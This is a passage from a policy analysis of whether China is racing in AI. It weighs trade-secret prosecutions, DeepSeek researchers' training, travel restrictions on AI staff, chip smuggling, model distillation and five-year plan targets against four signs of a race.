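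The court sentenced three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years and fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), according to the Taipei Times (2026). The fine could be suspended if the subsidiary compensated TSMC and paid the treasury. The subsidiary was the first company Taiwanese prosecutors had charged under the National Security Act. TSMC said during the investigation that the subsidiary was not a competitor and that no third party had received the secrets, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*.

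The court described a salesman's motive, and ARY News reported that it faulted the company for failing to supervise its employees. Yet the theft also matched a national plan. The Japanese government heavily subsidizes Rapidus, a company that plans to make 2-nanometer chips, and Rapidus's founding chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, once ran Tokyo Electron. A theft that matches a national plan was not necessarily committed for the state, and this applies to Chinese cases too.

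### Where China's AI researchers trained

If Chinese AI depended heavily on people trained abroad, recruitment would matter much more in any race. The most detailed evidence covers only one company, DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions (The Washington Times, 2025). Most of those with American experience had returned to China.

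The Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank behind the study, published an update in June 2026 that covered seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The drop is too small to mean much, especially since the update used a stricter rule for including authors.

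People with foreign experience were more important to DeepSeek than this suggests. Only ten of the 31 researchers who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. The 80 researchers with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for all researchers was 681, though a few heavily cited papers can raise an average far above the median.

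DeepSeek could probably have assembled a capable team without any American-trained researchers, but it would have lacked some of its best people. The figures do not show how many of them a talent program brought back.

Chinese companies also hire directly from American laboratories. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google, to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. American companies poach from one another too, so these hires show that Chinese companies are competing hard at the frontier, but they are much weaker evidence of the government's intentions.

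### Limits on travel abroad

Beijing has recently worked harder to keep its AI specialists in the country. DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports in March 2025, shortly after the company's R1 model became famous, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, officials warned leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, fearing that the travelers might leak technical information or that Washington might detain them as leverage.

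By May 2026 the restrictions also required top AI staff at other private companies, including Alibaba, to get official approval to go abroad, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long restricted travel by academics and by executives of state companies, but *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) noted that the focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new.

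In September, officials began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval for travel, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Bloomberg's findings, said that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families it covered. New State Council regulations took effect the same month. They let ministries stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

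Beijing treats its AI engineers as strategic assets, which fits a race better than ordinary technology acquisition. A country that only wanted foreign know-how would want its engineers to travel. Eighteenth-century Britain restricted emigration by its textile workers because it was ahead, and China now appears to believe it has AI secrets worth protecting.

But a travel ban protects existing knowledge and does not speed up research. The timing also fits poorly with a reaction to American breakthroughs, because the passport measures followed a Chinese success. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), officials became more worried when the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026 and also stopped Manus's founders from leaving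 China.

### Smuggled chips and copied models

Chip smuggling and distillation are two other ways to obtain American AI technology. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2024) describes smuggling as an old Communist Party method that is returning because of American export controls. Smuggling is stronger evidence of the state's intent than the court cases are only if the reported MSS working group really assists it.

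Distillation fits the signs of a race better than any of the thefts, because companies that use it want the newest American models and can start copying them soon after release. But these companies are trying to sell competing models, so distillation mostly shows that the companies are racing. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to the American model Claude. If the report is right, at least one part of the Chinese government was not directing what these companies did with American models.

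### How the evidence fits the four signs

**Tasking** is well documented for AI development and recruitment. The State Council set national targets and told officials to use the talent programs. But Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, wrote that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". For theft, the court record includes orders from officials in aviation cases but not in AI cases, and the reported MSS group is the only sign that AI theft was centrally directed.

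The evidence on **targets** points mostly toward broad development. AI comes first in the five-year plan's list of eight frontier sciences, but the others include nuclear fusion, deep-sea exploration and new medicines. The plan gives half a sentence to exploring ways to reach "general AI", meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and far more space to using AI in factories, clinics, schools and government offices. A government racing to build the most powerful model would probably have given general AI more space than these uses. The thefts are also spread across industries, even allowing for the way investigators choose their cases.

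The evidence on **cost** is mixed. For its priority technologies, the government wants to improve "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem and the weaker ones drop out. This wastes some money to save time. The travel limits also risk persuading ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. But the government is much more careful about data centers. The five-year plan promises only feasibility studies for the largest AI computing clusters, and says that infrastructure should be "neither insufficient nor excessive". Paying for huge clusters before anyone had shown a need for them would be much better evidence of a race.

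**Pace** is the hardest to judge. The 2017 plan is the clearest case of the central government reacting to foreign advances. Since then, American breakthroughs and American restrictions have come so close together that their effects are hard to separate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than two months after Washington imposed its broadest chip controls. The current five-year plan is the first since both, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out, so its emphasis on AI and chips could be a response to either. Where the timing is clearer, as with the push for "stranglehold" technologies in 2019, officials were reacting to the threat of being cut off.

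Attitudes in Beijing may also have changed. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were catching up, while many researchers found the new plan confident. If China is now close to the frontier, Beijing could have begun racing recently, even though it built most of its recruitment and acquisition system to catch up. Prosecutions of thefts from before 2023 could not have shown that change.
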